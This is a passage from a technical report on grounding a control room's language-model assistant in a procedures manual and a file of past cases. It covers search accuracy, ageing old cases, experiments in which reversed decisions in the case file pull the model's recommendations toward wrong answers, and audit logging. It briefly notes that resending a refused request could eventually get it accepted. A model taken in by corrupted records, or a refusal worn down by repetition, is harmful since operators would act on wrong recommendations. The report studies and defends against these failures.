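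This is weaker support for putting procedures before past cases than it first appears. The four levels don't include raw records of old faults, so the test never paired a procedure with a past case that contradicted it. Language models extract some of the procedures from old support tickets, so those procedures are past cases in another form. And for ordinary questions, the assistant looks for a similar solved ticket first.

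Searching in order also works only if the search finds the right procedure. Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *TSG Suggester*, tested several search methods on 314 incidents at Microsoft, where engineers choose from 112 troubleshooting guides. The best method ranked the guide that the engineer had used first in 54.78% of incidents and among the top five in 82.48%. It therefore left the guide out of the top five in 55 incidents. One difficulty is that guides describe solutions while incident reports describe symptoms. Another is that different teams write nearly identical guides. (The guide an engineer used may not have been the best one, so some of these misses may be good suggestions.)

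If the control room's software shows only the top procedure and hides the past cases, the model has nothing it can use to correct a wrong match. Showing several procedures is safer. When the model departs from the manual, staff should check whether the prompt included the right paragraph before they blame the model.

### Letting old cases expire

Agrawal and Suresh Babu reduce the weight of stored information as it ages, at a rate that depends on its type. If a text has similarity $\text{sim}$ to the new event, an age of $t$ days and a half-life of $\tau$ days, its score is

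$$R=\text{sim}\times 2^{-t/\tau}.$$

The half-life is five years for the structure of a database, two years for seasonal patterns, 90 days for a team's working arrangements and seven days for notes on a single incident. A 180-day-old text with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.76 with a two-year half-life and 0.23 with a 90-day half-life.

In a test with artificial data, using different half-lives worked better than no ageing, but using a single half-life for everything worked worse. The share of relevant results in the top five was 53.2% with four half-lives, 45.7% with no ageing and 39.4% with a single half-life. The system also never returned outdated facts, because it is designed to return only the newest fact of each type on a topic. A simple document store returned outdated facts in 36% of tests.

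The same system doesn't apply this expiry to the sequences of steps it extracts from past incidents. Agrawal and Suresh Babu acknowledge that when a change in the infrastructure makes such a sequence a poor choice, the system can detect this only from a drop in the number of new incidents that follow the sequence.

A case's age is a poor substitute for the version of the manual it was decided under. If an amendment changed a paragraph yesterday, last week's decision under that paragraph is invalid, even though the case is among the newest in the file. A ten-year-old case may still be a good guide if nobody has changed its paragraph. Expiry by age is more useful for facts that change without an announcement, such as which depot has a crane.

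### Hiding recorded decisions or making them again

Even an up-to-date file will contain some mistakes. Yao and colleagues tested two remedies. One shows the facts of past cases without the recorded decisions. The other has a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, without seeing the recorded decision, and shows the new decision instead.

Their file held 468 cases under the policies of invented organisations. They reversed up to half of the recorded decisions, either at random or starting with the cases that the search ranked highest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then decided the 34 borderline requests to those organisations, with the three best-matching cases in the prompt. The verifier was either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5. In the full version, it decided every retrieved case in a separate call. In the selective version, it first decided all three together, then looked again only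 at cases that it was unsure of or that matched the request unusually closely.

The researchers' preset goal was to cut their main measure by at least 70% when a random quarter of the file was wrong. The four versions fell short, cutting it by an estimated 31% to 50%, and each estimate's interval included zero.

The planned measure compared the decisions shown to the model with the correct ones, so it also counted the verifier's mistakes. A verifier never reads the stored decisions, so its mistakes are the same whether the file is perfect or half wrong. The measure therefore couldn't fall to zero, however well the verifier protected the model from the reversed records. In an additional analysis, the researchers instead measured how far the model's decisions moved toward the reversed records, compared with its decisions when the file was correct. The table gives the results, in percentage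 points, for a file that was one-quarter wrong.

| What the model saw | Random errors | Errors in the highest-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | +18.3 | +40.2 |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work each one out again | +10.8 | +39.2 |
| Facts without decisions | +2.9 | +16.7 |
| New decisions by DeepSeek, full version | −2.0 | +4.9 |
| New decisions by Haiku, full version | +3.9 | +9.8 |
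| New decisions by DeepSeek, selective version | +5.9 | +8.8 |
| New decisions by Haiku, selective version | −1.0 | +9.8 |
| No past cases | +7.8 | +18.6 |

By this measure, re-deciding the cases removed most of the damage. The researchers chose this measure after the planned one missed its target, so the result needs confirmation in a new experiment. Asking the model to check the stored decisions itself hardly helped when the errors were in the cases it was most likely to see. Taking the majority of four runs didn't help either (+17.6 and +43.1), because repetition reduces random errors but not a consistent bias.

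Hiding the decisions looks about as good as re-deciding under random errors and worse under targeted ones. The 16.7-point difference under targeted errors probably reflects lost guidance more than harm from the errors, because the comparison is with a model that saw correct decisions and followed them. The model in the last row had no past cases, so a wrong record couldn't mislead it, yet its decisions also differed by 18.6 points. An operator who wants the manual alone to govern may not mind losing that guidance, but the facts of the past cases can still influence the model when the decisions are hidden.

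Re-deciding the cases has a drawback that the table doesn't show. The new decisions are a model's reading of the written policy, so they no longer reflect the staff's discretion or unwritten practice, which were the reasons for consulting the cases. The method suits events for which the manual gives a definite answer. It may also have looked better here than it would elsewhere, because DeepSeek had confirmed most of the original decisions and then served as one of the verifiers.

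Automatic replacement can make a mostly correct file worse. Suppose a verifier is right 95% of the time and the file has 1,000 cases. If 250 of them are wrong, it corrects about 238 and introduces errors into about 38 that were right. If only 20 are wrong, it corrects 19 and introduces errors into 49. A control room with a mostly correct file should therefore use the verifier to flag disagreements and let staff decide them. In the second example, staff would review 68 cases instead of 1,000.

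### Moving fixed rules into a program

A program can enforce rules that need no judgement. It can tell whether a laboratory result is more than six months old by comparing two dates, and it would have stopped the pharmacy request that an agent sent one day too late. Online communities already enforce rules this way with tools such as Reddit's AutoModerator, which Chen and Zhang mention as a constitution in the form of code.

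In the control room, the model could read the report and fill in fields for the type of load, the condition of the batteries and the position of the lorry. A program would then look up whether the manual requires closure. Past cases could affect the result only by changing how the model fills in the fields, and the designer can prevent this by leaving the cases out of that prompt. The model can still misread the report, so staff should check a sample of the completed fields against the report.

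Rules in a program are also easier to check against each other. Agrawal and Suresh Babu looked for conflicting definitions of the same measurement, such as two teams' ways of calculating an error rate. Their F1 score was 0.876 when they compared the database queries behind the definitions and 0.751 when they compared only the text. They had planted the 74 conflicts themselves, so real ones may be harder to find. Chen and Zhang also caution that a rule in code can be as incomplete as one in prose. For example, a program that closes the road for every battery load will also close it for a van with one spare car battery.

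### Referring an event to a person

When neither the manual nor the file covers an event, the safest recommendation is usually to ask someone. The software should decide when to ask from things it can measure, such as whether any passage or case passed the similarity threshold, because a model's own account of its sources is unreliable. Agrawal and Suresh Babu's system uses a count of earlier incidents. Shen and colleagues' software works out why the assistant failed to solve a ticket, and passes the question to a person unless one cause has a probability above 80%.

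If the threshold is too strict, the software will refer so many events that staff stop reading them carefully. The operator can set the threshold by running the software on events of a type withheld from the file and counting how many it refers. The software should also refer events to a person when the manual conflicts with a valid past case, at least until the operator has seen how the model handles them.

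Each referral also reveals a gap in the manual. *PolicyBank* (2026) instructs a language model to turn experience with such gaps into clarifications of a policy. The model adds an entry when a task exposes a gap, revises the existing entry if it was incomplete, and keeps at most one entry per topic, which avoids the near-duplicates that caused problems for the search at Microsoft. In a control room, the person responsible for the manual should approve each entry, so that an unwritten practice either becomes an authorized rule or stops.

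### What to record for each decision

Staff can investigate a bad recommendation only if they can rebuild the prompt that led to it. Searching again a month later may return different passages, so the software should save the following for every event:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The report and the exact prompt, including the order of the passages | Running the same event again |
| Each manual passage, with its version and whether a person or a program wrote it | Finding decisions made under an old or faulty rule |
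| Each past case, with its date, its recorded decision and the version of the manual that applied | Finding decisions that a wrong or outdated case may have influenced |
| The similarity scores, including those just below the threshold | Telling a failed search from a gap in the manual |
| The model's name, dated version and settings | Noticing a change of model |
| The model's reasoning, if available, and its recommendation | Comparing its stated sources with tested ones |
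| What the operator finally did, and why | Adding a case to the file |

The last row matters because the file should store the operator's decision; otherwise, if the software stores the model's recommendation, the model's mistakes can become its precedents. The software should also link repeated reports of the same event. Tian and colleagues found that resending a refused request could eventually get it accepted, and separate records would hide this.

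A dated version isn't always available. When Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna through Microsoft's Azure service, the deployment name included a date, but replies from OpenAI's own service gave only "gpt-5.6-luna". An operator who sees only the undated name has to detect updates from the model's behaviour.

### When to repeat the swap test

How much each source influences the model depends on the model itself, the manual, the case file and the search software, so a change to any of them calls for a new test.

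| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or new version | The whole test on familiar and unseen events, after choosing borderline events again with the new model |
| Amended procedure | The swap test on events under that procedure, after checking that the search no longer returns its old cases |
| Many new cases, or corrections to old ones | The reversal of the recorded decisions on a sample of events, with a new search |
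| New search software or a new prompt | The four arms, with the manual first in half of the runs |
| No known change | A small fixed set of events every month, and again after any surprising recommendation |

For the monthly check, the control room should keep the same events and saved prompts each time. With 20 events and 10 runs of each version, reversing one source takes 400 runs. If the closure rates are near 50%, the margin of error for the change in that source's average effect from one month to the next is

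$$1.96\sqrt{2\times\frac{2\times0.25}{20\times10}}\approx0.14,$$

or 14 percentage points. This is enough to notice that the pull of past cases has risen from 20 points to 40, but a rise from 20 to 25 would go unnoticed. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.
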